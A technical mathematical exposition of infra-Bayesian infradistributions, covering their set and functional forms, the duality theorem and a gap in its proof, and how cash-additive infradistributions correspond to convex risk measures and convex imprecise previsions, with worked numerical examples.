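*Upper completeness.* If (m, b) is in H, then so is (m, b + c) for every c ≥ 0. The new pair's value is higher by c for every payoff, so adding it to H doesn't change the worst case. If payoffs can be arbitrarily large, raising b is the only change to a member that is harmless for this reason. Adding a pair (m′, b′) to the member, with m′ possibly signed, is harmless if m′(f) + b′ ≥ 0 for every payoff f. But if m′(f) were nonzero for some f, a large multiple of f or of −f would make the sum negative, so m′ must be zero. This argument fails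 when payoffs have to lie between 0 and 1.

For each measure m that occurs in H, the pair (m, b) with the lowest constant b is a minimal point. In the one-state example, the minimal points form the segment from (2, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The minimal points determine h, since every other member of H is a minimal point with a raised constant. Aryal and colleagues store only the corners, which are the minimal points that are not mixtures of other minimal points. In the example, these are the two original lines. Updating on an observation is a linear operation on a-measures before the final rescaling, so it creates no new corners, and the agent only has to update the points it has stored.

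*Projected compactness* requires that the measures in H, without their constants, all lie in one compact set of measures. This bounds their total mass and, when X is not compact, also means that for every ε > 0 a single compact subset of X contains all but ε of each measure's mass. With one state, only the bound on total mass matters. The curve (1 − e^(−x))/(1 − e^(−1)) is increasing and concave and passes through (0, 0) and (1, 1), but it has tangents of every positive slope, so the set of lines above it is not an infradistribution.

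*Normalisation* requires that some member of H has b = 0 and that the minimum of λ + b over H is 1. The payoff 0 has value b under (m, b), and the payoff 1 has value λ + b, so the condition means that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

If h(1) > h(0), a set that fails normalisation can be rescaled by subtracting h(0) from every constant and then dividing both m and b by h(1) − h(0). In the coin example, where the agent had seen heads, both environments had total mass 0.5. For the plan of saying "tails" after tails, their constants were 0.5 and 0.25, so h(0) = 0.25 and h(1) = 0.75. After rescaling, both total masses are 1 and the constants are 0.5 and 0. The value of saying "tails" stays at 0.5 and the value of saying "heads" falls from 0.25 to 0, so the agent's choice is the same.

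Fixing h(0) and h(1) is natural when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, because these are the worst and best possible payoffs. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the choice is more arbitrary once all bounded payoffs are allowed. As alternatives, they mention requiring h(−1) = −1 or requiring h to have slope 1 at the payoff 0 in the direction of larger constants.

### The conditions on the functional

The other form of the definition adds two conditions to monotonicity, concavity and normalisation. First, the functional h must be Lipschitz, meaning that |h(f) − h(g)| is at most a fixed multiple of ‖f − g‖. Second, h must have compact almost-support, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a compact set such that |h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ε‖f − g‖ whenever the payoffs f and g agree on that set.

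The two lists do not match line by line, because any set of a-measures, convex or not, gives a concave functional.

| Set H | Functional h |
|---|---|
| Each member is an affine function of the payoff | Concavity |
| Each measure m is nonnegative | Monotonicity |
| Convexity, closure, upper completeness | No condition: they select one set among all those that give the same h |
| Projected compactness | Lipschitz condition and compact almost-support |
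| Lowest b is 0, lowest λ + b is 1 | h(0) = 0, h(1) = 1 |

### The duality theorem

Theorem 1 of the December post states that the two forms of the definition correspond one to one. The formula at the start of this discussion leads from H to h. In the other direction, H is the set of all pairs (m, b) with

b ≥ h*(m), where h*(m) = sup over f of (h(f) − m(f)).

The inequality holds exactly when m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff f. So H contains every a-measure whose values lie on or above h, just as the set in the one-state example contains every line on or above the graph. The function h* is the convex conjugate of −h(−f), and H is the region on or above the graph of h*.

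*From the set to the functional.* Suppose that H meets its five conditions. For each member (m, b) of H, m(f) + b is affine and nondecreasing in f, so the infimum h is concave and monotone. Let L be an upper bound on the total masses in H. Replacing f by g changes each member's value, and therefore h, by at most L‖f − g‖, so h is Lipschitz. By Prokhorov's theorem, projected compactness gives, for every ε, a compact set outside which each measure in H has mass at most ε. If f and g agree on that set, replacing f by g changes h by at most ε‖f − g‖, so h has compact almost-support. Normalisation of h is immediate.

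*From the functional to the set.* Now suppose that h meets its conditions, and define H by b ≥ h*(m).

1. *The members are a-measures.* Setting f = 0 gives h*(m) ≥ h(0) = 0, so b ≥ 0. As with risk measures, monotonicity makes h*(m) infinite if m is negative anywhere, so only nonnegative measures occur in H.

2. *H is convex, closed and upper-complete.* For each payoff f, the pairs with b ≥ h(f) − m(f) form a closed half-space, and raising b never leads out of it. H is the intersection of these half-spaces.

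3. *H has projected compactness.* Let L be the Lipschitz constant of h, and take the constant payoff −t for some t > 0. Its value under h is at least −Lt, and its value under (m, b) is b − λt. If λ were greater than L, the second number would fall below the first for large t. So no total mass exceeds L. Compact almost-support limits the mass outside a compact set by the same reasoning, with payoffs that are zero on the set in place of constants.

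4. *H gives back h.* By construction, no member of H gives f a value below h(f), so it is enough to find one that gives exactly h(f). The region on or below the graph of h is convex. The Hahn–Banach theorem, which extends the separation of convex sets by hyperplanes to infinitely many dimensions, therefore provides a tangent at f: an affine function of payoffs that is never below h and equals h at f. If its linear part is integration against a measure m and its constant is b, then (m, b) is the member we need.

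Normalisation follows from the tangents at the payoffs 0 and 1.

To complete the correspondence, we show that two different sets meeting the conditions cannot give the same h. Let H meet the conditions, and let (m₀, b₀) be a pair outside it. Since H is closed and convex, a hyperplane separates the pair from H, so there are a payoff f and a number t for which m₀(f) + tb₀ is less than the infimum of m(f) + tb over H. The number t cannot be negative, because b can increase without limit within H. If t is zero, we can replace it with a small positive number, since no constant in H is negative. Dividing by t then gives m₀(f/t) + b₀ < h(f/t), so (m₀, b₀) violates b ≥ h*(m). H therefore contains every pair that satisfies this inequality, and h determines H.

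### Linear functionals that are not measures

Step 4 has a gap because Kosoy and Appel's proof treats every continuous linear functional on C_b(X) as integration against a signed measure. Delbaen (2022), in *Convex Increasing Functionals on C_b(X) Spaces*, points out that this is true when X is compact but not for all Polish spaces. Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi (2015), in *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures*, give an example on the natural numbers. They construct a size function that is additive for finitely many disjoint sets but not for infinitely many, since every finite set has size 0 and the set of all natural numbers has size 1. Integrating a payoff against this function gives a value that does not depend on the payoff at any finite set of points and equals the payoff's limit if it converges.

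This functional is monotone, linear, Lipschitz and normalised, but no a-measure lies above it, so the set H would be empty. An affine function that is never below a linear functional must have the same linear part, and here that linear part is not a measure. The functional is not an infradistribution because it lacks compact almost-support. Compact sets of natural numbers are finite, and a payoff that is 0 on a finite set and 1 everywhere else has value 1, however large the finite set is.

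The same condition closes the gap in general. Let ℓ(f) + b be the tangent from step 4, and let g be a payoff between 0 and 1 that vanishes on the compact set corresponding to ε. Then h(−tg) ≥ −εt for every t > 0. Since the tangent is never below h, b − tℓ(g) ≥ −εt, and letting t grow gives ℓ(g) ≤ ε. So ℓ assigns almost no weight outside a large compact set. On the compact set itself, payoffs that decrease pointwise to 0 do so uniformly, by Dini's theorem. Hence ℓ(fₙ) tends to 0 whenever the payoffs fₙ decrease pointwise to 0, and ℓ is integration against a measure by the Daniell–Stone theorem. So Theorem 1 is true as stated, but its proof needs this extra step.

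Delbaen, who co-introduced coherent risk measures, reaches the same kind of representation without tangents in the dual space of C_b(X). His theorem applies to convex, increasing functionals F with F(0) = 0 such that F(fₙ) rises to F(f) whenever the payoffs fₙ rise pointwise to a payoff f. Every such F is the supremum of m(f) − F*(m) over nonnegative measures m, where F* is its convex conjugate. If h is an infradistribution, then F(f) = −h(−f) satisfies these assumptions. In particular, payoffs that rise to a limit converge uniformly on compact sets, so the Lipschitz condition and compact almost-support ensure that F(fₙ) converges to F(f). The proof uses the set of all pairs (m, t) with t ≥ F*(m), which for this F is H. The central object of infra-Bayesianism therefore also occurs in the mathematics of risk measures, although Delbaen's theorem requires neither F(1) = 1 nor a Lipschitz condition.

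One can also switch to the mixed topology on payoffs, for which the continuous linear functionals are exactly the signed measures when the underlying space is Polish. *Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on C_b* (Nendel, 2022) shows that a convex monotone functional can be represented by countably additive measures exactly when it is lower semicontinuous in that topology.

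### Without monotonicity or concavity

The theorem fails without monotonicity. With two states, let h(f) = 2f₁ − f₂. This functional is linear, therefore concave, and satisfies every other condition. But it is not monotone, because it falls when the payoff in the second state rises. The only affine functions on or above h are h itself and h plus a positive constant, all with weights 2 and −1. A measure cannot have a negative weight, so no a-measure lies on or above h, and H is empty.

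Without concavity, H can still exist but give back a different functional. Suppose we change the one-state example between 0 and 1 so that h stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1. Any line on or above this graph is on or above both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its value at x = 0.5 is at least 0.5. H therefore gives the payoff 0.5 a value of 0.5, whereas h gave it 0. In general, H gives back only the smallest concave function above h, so an agent that relied on H would overestimate what it can count on.

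In other cases, no a-measure lies on or above h. With two states, let h(f) be the larger of f₁ and f₂. An a-measure on or above h would have to lie on or above both f₁ and f₂. The first condition requires the measure to have all its mass, 1, on the first state, and the second requires all of it to be on the second state. No measure satisfies both, so H is again empty. Intersecting the sets of two contradictory hypotheses also gives an empty set.

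### Four subclasses

An infradistribution may have additional properties that simplify both of its forms. Kosoy and Appel prove the following equivalences.

| Class | Condition on h | Minimal points |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | h(af) = a·h(f) for a ≥ 0 | b = 0 |
| Cohomogeneous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) for a ≥ 0 | λ + b = 1 |
| Cash-additive | h(f + c) = h(f) + c for every constant c | λ = 1 |
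| Crisp | h(af + c) = a·h(f) + c for a ≥ 0 and every constant c | λ = 1 and b = 0 |

The first one-state example belongs to none of these classes, since its minimal points include (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5).

Kosoy and Appel prove the first two rows by separating convex sets, but the formula for h* gives a shorter argument. The smallest constant b that can be paired with a measure m is h*(m), the supremum of h(f) − m(f). If h is homogeneous, this supremum is either 0 or infinite, like the minimal penalty of a coherent risk measure, so every minimal point has b = 0. Conversely, if every minimal point has b = 0, then h(f) is an infimum of integrals m(f), which scale with f, so h is homogeneous. For example, with one state, h(x) = min(x, 2x) is homogeneous. Its graph is two rays that meet at 0, and its minimal points have b = 0 and λ between 1 and 2.

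Cohomogeneous infradistributions have the same property around the payoff 1. Define k(f) = h(1 + f) − 1. The condition in the table says that k(af) = a·k(f). Replacing f by 1 + f in the formula for h* gives

h*(m) = 1 − λ + sup over f of (k(f) − m(f)),

and this last supremum is again 0 or infinite. So the minimal points have b = 1 − λ, and their total mass is at most 1. With one state, the lower of x and 0.5x + 0.5 is cohomogeneous, and the rays of its graph meet at (1, 1). Kosoy and Appel interpret such a minimal point as an experiment that takes place with probability λ and otherwise pays 1.

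For cash-additive infradistributions, λ = 1 follows from the same calculation that restricted convex risk measures to probability measures. That calculation uses only the values of h on constant payoffs. Conversely, if every measure in H has total mass 1, adding c to a payoff raises its value under each member of H by c, and so raises h by c. Therefore, if h(c) = c for every constant payoff c, then h(f + c) = h(f) + c for every payoff f.

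With one state, the only cash-additive infradistribution is h(x) = x. With two states, a cash-additive infradistribution can have measures with different constants. For example, let h(f) be the lower of 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂ and f₁ + 0.25. Doubling the payoff (−1, 1) to (−2, 2) changes its value from −0.75 to −1.75, which is more than twice as bad, so h is not homogeneous even though it is cash-additive.

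Kosoy and Appel often need cash-additivity when an environment unfolds in stages. Suppose one infradistribution describes the first stage and, for each outcome x, another describes the second. If a payoff f(x) depends only on x, the second stage should not change its value. But x is already fixed in the second stage, so the payoff is a constant there, and an infradistribution that is not cash-additive may assign that constant a value other than f(x).

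A crisp infradistribution is both homogeneous and cash-additive. Any two of the first three properties in the table imply the third, because the same is true of the equations b = 0, λ + b = 1 and λ = 1. A homogeneous infradistribution is also crisp if no measure in it has total mass above 1, since b = 0 and normalisation requires λ + b ≥ 1, so λ must equal 1.

The minimal points of a crisp infradistribution form a compact convex set of probability measures, and h(f) is the lowest expected value of f over this set. Such sets are much older than infra-Bayesianism. Aryal and colleagues cite Isaac Levi's 1980 work on credal probability and Peter Walley's 1991 theory of lower previsions. Kosoy's hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is zero is also crisp. Its set includes every measure that assigns probability 1 to a single sequence fitting the pattern, so h(f) is the lowest value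 of f on any such sequence.

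## Is the constant term the penalty, and with which sign?

The lowest constant that an infradistribution h can pair with a measure m is h*(m). To compare this constant with a penalty, let ρ be a normalised convex risk measure with minimal penalty α, set h = −ρ, and take a probability measure μ. Then

h*(μ) = sup over f of (h(f) − μ(f)), by definition

= sup over f of (−ρ(f) − μ(f)), because h = −ρ

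= sup over f of (μ(−f) − ρ(f)), because −μ(f) = μ(−f)

= α(μ).

The lowest constant is the minimal penalty, with a plus sign. The representation of ρ leads to the same result. Negating it turns the supremum into an infimum and changes the sign of both terms:

h(f) = −sup over μ of (μ(−f) − α(μ)) = inf over μ of (μ(f) + α(μ)).

So the change from ρ to h already accounts for the sign.

The set contains no other measures, because cash-additivity makes h*(m) infinite unless m has total mass 1. Conversely, if h is a cash-additive infradistribution, then −h is monotone, cash-invariant, convex and normalised. Up to sign, the cash-additive infradistributions are therefore the normalised convex risk measures that satisfy the Lipschitz condition and have compact almost-support. On a finite set of states, every convex risk measure meets both conditions, so the two classes coincide.

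Economists arrived at the plus sign without starting from risk measures. In *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) rank options by the minimum, over probability measures p, of expected utility plus an index c(p). Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give a formula for the smallest such index. It is the supremum, over all options, of the utility of a sure outcome that the decision-maker likes as much as the option, minus the option's expected utility under p. The utility of that sure outcome is the option's value, so this is the formula for h*.

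### Why the constant is added

In a minimum over models, adding a positive constant to one model's value makes that model less likely to determine the result, as a penalty should. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2003) describes, but does not recommend, a practice with the opposite sign. An assessor who knows little about probability asks several experts for the expected value of a payoff, subtracts something from some of the answers out of caution or distrust, and adopts the lowest resulting value.

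Suppose a trusted expert values a payoff at 5, a distrusted expert values it at 4, and the assessor uses the lower figure. Subtracting 2 from the distrusted expert's figure lowers the assessor's value from 4 to 2, so the distrusted expert gains influence. Adding 2 instead raises that figure to 6, so the assessor uses the trusted expert's 5. Subtraction also gives the payoff 0 a value of −2, even though every expert would value it at 0.

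The risk measure ρ is the largest penalised expected loss over all models. Its formula has to subtract the penalty, because lowering a model's value reduces its influence on the maximum.

The minus sign also appears in ultradistributions, an optimistic counterpart of infradistributions that Kosoy and Appel define without having a particular use in mind. An ultradistribution gives a payoff the highest value of m(f) + b over its set, and its constants satisfy b ≤ 0. Required capital provides an example if we treat it as a function of the loss g = −f:

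ρ(−g) = sup over μ of (μ(g) − α(μ)).

This functional is convex and increasing in g, and its constants −α(μ) are zero or less.

Kosoy and Appel point out that every crisp infradistribution h has a dual ultradistribution −h(−f) with the same probability measures. The formula for the dual also works if h is merely cash-additive, but then every constant term changes sign. If h is not cash-additive, the formula can fail because −h(−1) need not be 1.

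| Functional | Formula | Constant attached to μ |
|---|---|---|
| Risk measure ρ(f) | sup of μ(−f) − α(μ) | −α(μ) |
| Infradistribution h(f) = −ρ(f) | inf of μ(f) + α(μ) | +α(μ) |
| Ultradistribution −h(−f) = ρ(−f) | sup of μ(f) − α(μ) | −α(μ) |

### Two equally likely states

The entropic risk measure illustrates the role of the constant term. Let P give each of two states probability 0.5, and let the payoff f be 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Then ρ(f) = log(0.5 + 0.5e^(−1)) = −0.380, and h(f) = 0.380.

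To obtain this value from the infimum, write q for the probability of the second, better state. The expected payoff is q, and the constant is the relative entropy

log 2 + q·log q + (1 − q)·log(1 − q).

Under P, the expectation is 0.5 and the constant is 0. Lowering q reduces the expectation and raises the constant. The constant rises slowly at first, so at q = 0.4 it is only 0.020 and the sum is 0.420. The sum is lowest where the constant rises as fast as the expectation falls, at log((1 − q)/q) = 1, or q = 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.269. There the expectation is 0.269 and the constant is 0.111, which add up to 0.380. At q = 0.1, the constant is 0.368 and the sum is back up to 0.468.

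The risk measure uses the same two numbers with opposite signs. The expected loss is −0.269, and subtracting the penalty of 0.111 gives −0.380, so the holder could withdraw 0.380 and the position would stay acceptable. The dual ultradistribution maximises q minus the constant. It puts probability 0.731 on the better state, so the payoff's value is 0.731 − 0.111 = 0.620.

If we kept the infimum but subtracted the relative entropy, the minimum would be at q = 0, the model that puts all its mass on the worse state and is as far from P as possible. A payoff that is never negative would then have the value −0.693.

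### Matching the other parts

A penalty function need not be minimal, but the set of an infradistribution must be convex, closed and upper-complete. Any penalty function β that represents ρ gives a set of pairs (μ, β(μ)), and completing this set to meet these conditions has the same effect as replacing β with the minimal penalty.

The earlier penalty, which is 0 at q = 0.4 and q = 0.6 and infinite elsewhere, gives the two pairs (0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0), where q stands for the measure. Convexity adds the segment between them, and upper completeness adds every point above the segment. The result is the strip with 0.4 ≤ q ≤ 0.6 and b ≥ 0, whose lower edge is the minimal penalty. Setting the penalty to 7 at q = 0.5 adds the pair (0.5, 7), which the strip already contains. If the penalty is instead 0 on the open interval between 0.4 and 0.6, convexity and upper completeness leave out the two vertical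 sides of the strip, and closure adds them.

Normalisation is simpler than for general infradistributions. The condition h(0) = 0 means that the lowest constant is 0, and h(1) = 1 then follows from cash-additivity. Föllmer and Weber also allow risk measures with ρ(0) ≠ 0, whose penalties can be as low as −ρ(0). If a supervisor requires capital of 2 even for an empty position, the lowest penalty is −2, which cannot be the constant of an a-measure. Subtracting 2 from ρ adds 2 to every penalty, so the lowest becomes 0.

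| Convex risk measure | Cash-additive infradistribution |
|---|---|
| Minimal penalty α(μ) | Lowest constant b paired with μ |
| Infinite penalty | μ does not occur in the set |
| Penalty function that need not be minimal | Set of pairs that need not be convex, closed or upper-complete |
| ρ(0) = 0: lowest penalty is 0 | h(0) = 0: lowest constant is 0 |
| Coherent: α is always 0 or ∞ | Crisp: every minimal point has b = 0 |

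### What a constant does to a bet

An agent with a crisp belief and utility linear in money stakes either as much as it can on a single bet or nothing, as Kosoy remarked in a forum discussion of the theory. Let w be the agent's sure wealth, and let a bet pay tg if the agent stakes t. For a crisp h,

h(w + tg) = w + t·h(g).

The value is linear in the stake, so the agent bets the maximum if h(g) is positive and abstains if it is negative. Suppose the bet pays even odds. If the agent believes the probability of winning is between 0.55 and 0.65, its worst case is an expected gain of 0.1 per unit staked, and it bets the maximum. If the range is 0.45 to 0.65, the worst case is an expected loss of 0.1 per unit, and it bets nothing.

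The rule applies only to a bet considered on its own. In the earlier hedging example, where the first state has probability 0.3 or 0.6, a crisp agent that owns the bet on the first state does best to exchange exactly half of it for a bet on the second.

A constant can make an intermediate stake optimal. Suppose an agent can stake t on an even-odds bet and has two models. In the first, the agent wins with probability 0.6 and the constant is 0. In the second, it wins with probability 0.4 and the constant is b. The value of staking t is the lower of 0.2t and b − 0.2t. With b = 0, the belief is crisp and the agent does not bet. With b = 0.1, the value rises until t = 0.25 and then falls, so the agent stakes 0.25. Raising the stake increases the expected loss under the second model but leaves its constant unchanged, so that model determines the value once the stake exceeds 0.25.

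The entropic functional behaves in the same way, but with a constant for every probability. If P gives the agent a 0.6 chance of winning t and a 0.4 chance of losing it, the value of the bet is

−log(0.6e^(−t) + 0.4e^t).

It is highest at t = ½·log 1.5 = 0.203, where it equals 0.020. Above t = 0.405 it is negative, so the agent would rather not bet at all than bet that much. With the parameter γ, the best stake is 0.203/γ, which increases without limit as γ falls to 0.

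At the best stake, the minimising model gives the agent exactly a 0.5 chance of winning. The bet is fair under this model, so its whole value of 0.020 comes from the constant term. The bet has to be fair at the best stake, because if the minimising model made it favourable, a slightly larger stake would have a higher value, and if the model made it unfavourable, a slightly smaller stake would.

Constants are not the only source of intermediate stakes. Kosoy's own example has none, and relies on a measure with total mass 3 instead.

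It is less obvious what such a belief implies about the world. A crisp belief guarantees the same h(f) whichever distribution in its set is true. With constants, the guarantee depends on which distribution is true. Since h(f) ≤ μ(f) + α(μ), an agent that chooses f can expect at least h(f) − α(μ) if μ is the true distribution. In the entropic bet, the guarantee is 0.020 if the true probability of winning is 0.6, and 0 if it is 0.5. If it is 0.45, the constant is 0.046, so the guarantee is −0.025, slightly below the actual expected payoff of −0.020. Kosoy therefore compares these beliefs to fuzzy sets of distributions, which is where the name "crisp" comes from.

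We cannot tell from the agent's stakes alone whether it has such a belief. Föllmer and Weber note that the entropic value of a payoff is also its certainty equivalent (the sure amount valued equally) for an agent with exponential utility. Someone who is certain that the probability of winning is 0.6, but has the utility function −e^(−x), would also stake 0.203. The two agents make the same choices among payoffs whose probabilities P specifies, although the first doubts the probabilities and the second dislikes risk. According to a result that Föllmer and Weber trace to Bruno de Finetti in 1931, the entropic family, including its risk-neutral limit, contains the only convex risk measures whose values are also certainty equivalents for a single probability measure and utility function.

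### Had earlier work gone beyond crisp sets?

In December 2020, Kosoy and Appel wrote that earlier work on imprecise probability did not seem to have generalised beyond crisp infradistributions, and that dynamically consistent updating requires such a generalisation. An agent is dynamically consistent if, after an observation, it still wants to carry out the plan it preferred beforehand.

Convex risk measures had gone beyond the crisp case by 2002. Even on two states, the entropic risk measure is a non-crisp infradistribution with its sign changed. The variational preferences of Maccheroni and colleagues followed in 2006. They include the multiplier preferences that Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced into macroeconomics, whose index is a multiple of relative entropy. These models come from finance and economics. But the claim would be wrong even if it concerned only imprecise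 probability, because Pelessoni and Vicig's 2003 paper works inside Walley's theory of lower previsions and appeared at ISIPTA, a conference in that field.

A lower prevision gives the highest price at which an agent would buy each payoff. Walley calls these prices coherent if the agent cannot incur a sure loss by buying some payoffs and selling one other payoff at these prices, in any amounts. Coherent lower previsions correspond to crisp infradistributions. Pelessoni and Vicig impose the condition only when the total amount bought equals the amount sold, and call the resulting prices convex. The name refers to the weights in the purchases, and the price functional is concave.

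Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Convex Imprecise Previsions for Risk Measurement*, use simple trades to derive the familiar axioms from this condition. Write h for the price functional. If the agent buys one unit of f + c and sells one unit of f, it receives

c − h(f + c) + h(f)

in every state. This must not be negative, so h(f + c) ≤ h(f) + c. Buying f and selling f + c gives the reverse inequality, and together they make h cash-additive. For concavity, the agent buys p units of f and 1 − p units of g, and sells one unit of their mixture. The payoffs cancel, and what remains is the price of the mixture minus the weighted average of the two prices. Positive homogeneity does not follow. To prove that h(2f) is at least 2h(f), the agent would have to buy two units of f and sell one unit of 2f, and these amounts are not equal.

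The 2003 paper then represents every convex lower prevision as a minimum of P(f) + α(P) over precise previsions P, which are linear expectations. If h(0) = 0, the smallest α is 0. It also defines the set of all pairs (Q, r) with

Q(f) + r ≥ h(f) for every payoff f,

where Q is a precise prevision and r is a number. The same inequality defines the set H of an infradistribution, except that every Q here has total mass 1. For upper previsions, which are selling prices, the paper has a supremum of P(f) + α(P) with α at most 0, as in an ultradistribution. Pelessoni and Vicig even make the connection to finance, by treating the risk of f as the upper prevision of −f.

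So cash-additive infradistributions had a close counterpart in imprecise probability seventeen years before Kosoy and Appel's claim. It is not exact, because Pelessoni and Vicig don't require compactness and their precise previsions need not be countably additive. The oversight is understandable, since Baroni, Pelessoni and Vicig observed in *Generalizing Dutch Risk Measures Through Imprecise Previsions* (2009) that the relationships between risk measures and imprecise probability had received relatively little attention.

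Earlier work also studied updating outside the crisp case. In a second 2006 paper, on dynamic variational preferences, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini give a condition under which these preferences are consistent over time. Multiplier preferences satisfy it, but mean-variance preferences, which trade off the average payoff against its variance, do not. Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, characterise the dynamically consistent update rules for a broad class of preferences that includes the variational ones. In imprecise probability, Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Uncertainty modelling and conditioning with convex imprecise previsions*, extend their theory to conditional previsions and study how Walley's generalised Bayes rule applies to them. Pelessoni and Vicig (2016) weaken the requirements further, to 2-convexity, a condition that even Value at Risk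 satisfies.

The infra-Bayesian update rule provides the stronger case for novelty. It does not always preserve cash-additivity, so it can turn a belief that Pelessoni and Vicig's theorem covers into one with total masses other than 1, which the theorem excludes.

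## What changes when payoffs must lie between 0 and 1?

The constant equals the penalty if payoffs can be any bounded continuous functions. Kosoy and Appel's first version of the theory, from August 2020, allows only continuous payoffs between 0 and 1 on a compact metric space X. There are then fewer payoffs to check, so more affine functions lie on or above h, and for some measures a constant smaller than the penalty is enough.

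When payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, more lines stay on or above h. In the earlier one-state example, h(x) is the lower of 2x and 0.5x + 0.5. The line 3x drops below h only when x is negative, and the constant line 1 only when x is above 1, so both now stay on or above h. So does 2 − x, which has slope −1. No measure has a total mass of −1, so the set of lines on or above h now includes some that are not a-measures.

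### Signed affine measures

Any signed measure m is a difference m₊ − m₋ of two measures concentrated on disjoint sets. A signed affine measure, or sa-measure, is a pair (m, b) where b is at least m₋(X), the mass of the negative part. These are exactly the pairs for which m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every payoff f between 0 and 1, because m(f) is lowest when f is 1 where m is negative and 0 elsewhere, which gives −m₋(X). Continuous payoffs can bring m(f) arbitrarily close to this value.

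Kosoy and Appel's notation can mislead because they write the negative part of m as a negative number. Thus m = m⁺ + m⁻, and the condition becomes b + m⁻(1) ≥ 0. If m has weights 2 and −1 on two states, their m⁻(1) is −1, whereas in most textbooks it would be 1. Appel later agreed in the comments that the usual sign would be better.

The extra pairs matter even when comparing only a-measures. Suppose there are two states, and one a-measure has value f₁ while another has value f₂ + 1. The second value is never below the first, because f₁ is at most 1 and f₂ is at least 0. Subtracting the first pair from the second gives weights −1 and 1 and the constant 1, which is an sa-measure but not an a-measure.

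The upper completion of a set therefore adds every sa-measure to every member. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for a closed convex set, this adds every pair that can be added without changing any worst case. A minimal point is a member that is not the sum of another member and a nonzero sa-measure. In the December version, lowering b as far as possible gives a minimal point. In the August version, the measure may also have to change, and the proof that every member lies above some minimal point uses Zorn's lemma. The minimal points still determine h, and two closed convex sets give the same h exactly when they have the same minimal points.

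In the one-state example, the strip between the slopes 0.5 and 2 expands to include every slope. The least constant is 1 − λ for slopes λ below 0.5 and 0 for λ above 2. The minimal points are still the segment from (2, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). For example, the line 3x is 2x plus the sa-measure (1, 0), and the constant line 1 is 0.5x + 0.5 plus the sa-measure (−0.5, 0.5).

### The original duality theorems

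In the August version, an infradistribution is a nonempty, closed, convex and upper-complete set of sa-measures with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Its minimal points must be a-measures, and h must be uniformly continuous. If the total masses of the minimal points also have a common upper bound, Kosoy and Appel call the infradistribution bounded.

By Theorem 4 of the August post, the functional h obtained from the set is concave, monotone, normalised and uniformly continuous on payoffs between 0 and 1 (Lipschitz if the infradistribution is bounded), and h(f) = −∞ for every payoff f with a value outside this interval. The last property follows from upper completeness. Suppose f(x) = 1.2 for some state x. The pair with mass −1 on x and constant 1 is an sa-measure, and its value at f is −1.2 + 1 = −0.2. We can add any multiple of this pair to a member of the set, so the infimum at f is −∞. If f(x) is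 negative, multiples of the pair with mass 1 on x and constant 0 have the same effect.

Theorem 5 leads back from the functional to the set, which contains the pairs (m, b) with b ≥ κ(m), where

κ(m) = sup over payoffs f between 0 and 1 of (h(f) − m(f)).

This is the earlier formula for h*(m) with the supremum taken over fewer payoffs. Both h(f) and m(f) are bounded on these payoffs, so κ(m) is finite for every signed measure m.

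When all bounded payoffs are allowed, monotonicity makes h*(m) infinite if m is negative anywhere. When payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, it only keeps such measures out of the minimal points. Suppose (m, b) is in the set and m has a negative part. Given a payoff f, let g equal 1 wherever m is negative and f elsewhere. (If g is not continuous, continuous payoffs above f approximate it.) By monotonicity, m(g) + b ≥ h(g) ≥ h(f), and m(g) equals m₊(f) − m₋(X). So the pair (m₊, b − m₋(X)) is also in the set. The original pair is the sum of this one and the sa-measure (−m₋, m₋(X)), so it is not minimal.

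### The least constant as an infimal convolution

Start now with an infradistribution h on all bounded payoffs, and restrict it to payoffs between 0 and 1. How does κ depend on the original h*? The answer uses an operation that also occurs in the theory of risk sharing. If two agents with risk measures ρ₁ and ρ₂ divide a position f between them, their lowest possible total risk is

inf over g of (ρ₁(f − g) + ρ₂(g)),

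which is the infimal convolution of ρ₁ and ρ₂. Barrieu and El Karoui (2018), in *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives via Minimization of Risk Measures*, show that its penalty is the sum of the two agents' penalties. For example, a fair bet that wins or loses 1 has an entropic risk of 0.43 for a single agent. If two such agents take half of it each, the total is 0.24.

Restricting payoffs reverses the roles of sum and convolution. It amounts to adding a barrier to −h, equal to 0 for payoffs between 0 and 1 and infinite for all others. The conjugates then combine by infimal convolution:

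κ(m) = min over m′ of (h*(m′) + (m − m′)₋(X)).

The second term is the conjugate of the barrier, because the largest value of (m′ − m)(f) over payoffs f between 0 and 1 is the mass of the negative part of m − m′.

One direction is short. For any m′ and any payoff f between 0 and 1, h(f) is at most m′(f) + h*(m′). Subtracting m(f) gives

h(f) − m(f) ≤ h*(m′) + (m′ − m)(f) ≤ h*(m′) + (m − m′)₋(X).

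So κ(m) cannot exceed the right-hand side for any m′.

For the other direction, the affine function m(f) + κ(m) lies on or above h for payoffs between 0 and 1, though perhaps not elsewhere. Setting it to +∞ elsewhere gives a convex function that is never below h. Since h is concave and continuous, the Hahn–Banach theorem provides an affine function m′(f) + b′ between the two. This affine function is on or above h for all bounded payoffs, so b′ ≥ h*(m′). For payoffs between 0 and 1, it is also on or below m(f) + κ(m), so κ(m) − b′ ≥ (m − m′)₋(X). Together, these inequalities give κ(m) ≥ h*(m′) + (m − m′)₋(X), so this m′ attains the minimum.

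If h is cash-additive, h*(m′) is the penalty α(m′) for a probability measure and infinite otherwise. For a probability measure μ, the formula becomes

κ(μ) = min over μ′ of (α(μ′) + TV(μ, μ′)),

where the total variation distance TV(μ, μ′) is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and μ′ give to the same event. Here one can also see that a minimum exists without the Hahn–Banach theorem. The probability measures on a compact metric space form a compact set, both terms are lower semicontinuous in μ′, and a lower semicontinuous function attains its minimum on a compact set. Barrieu and El Karoui use the same argument to find a worst model for each payoff.

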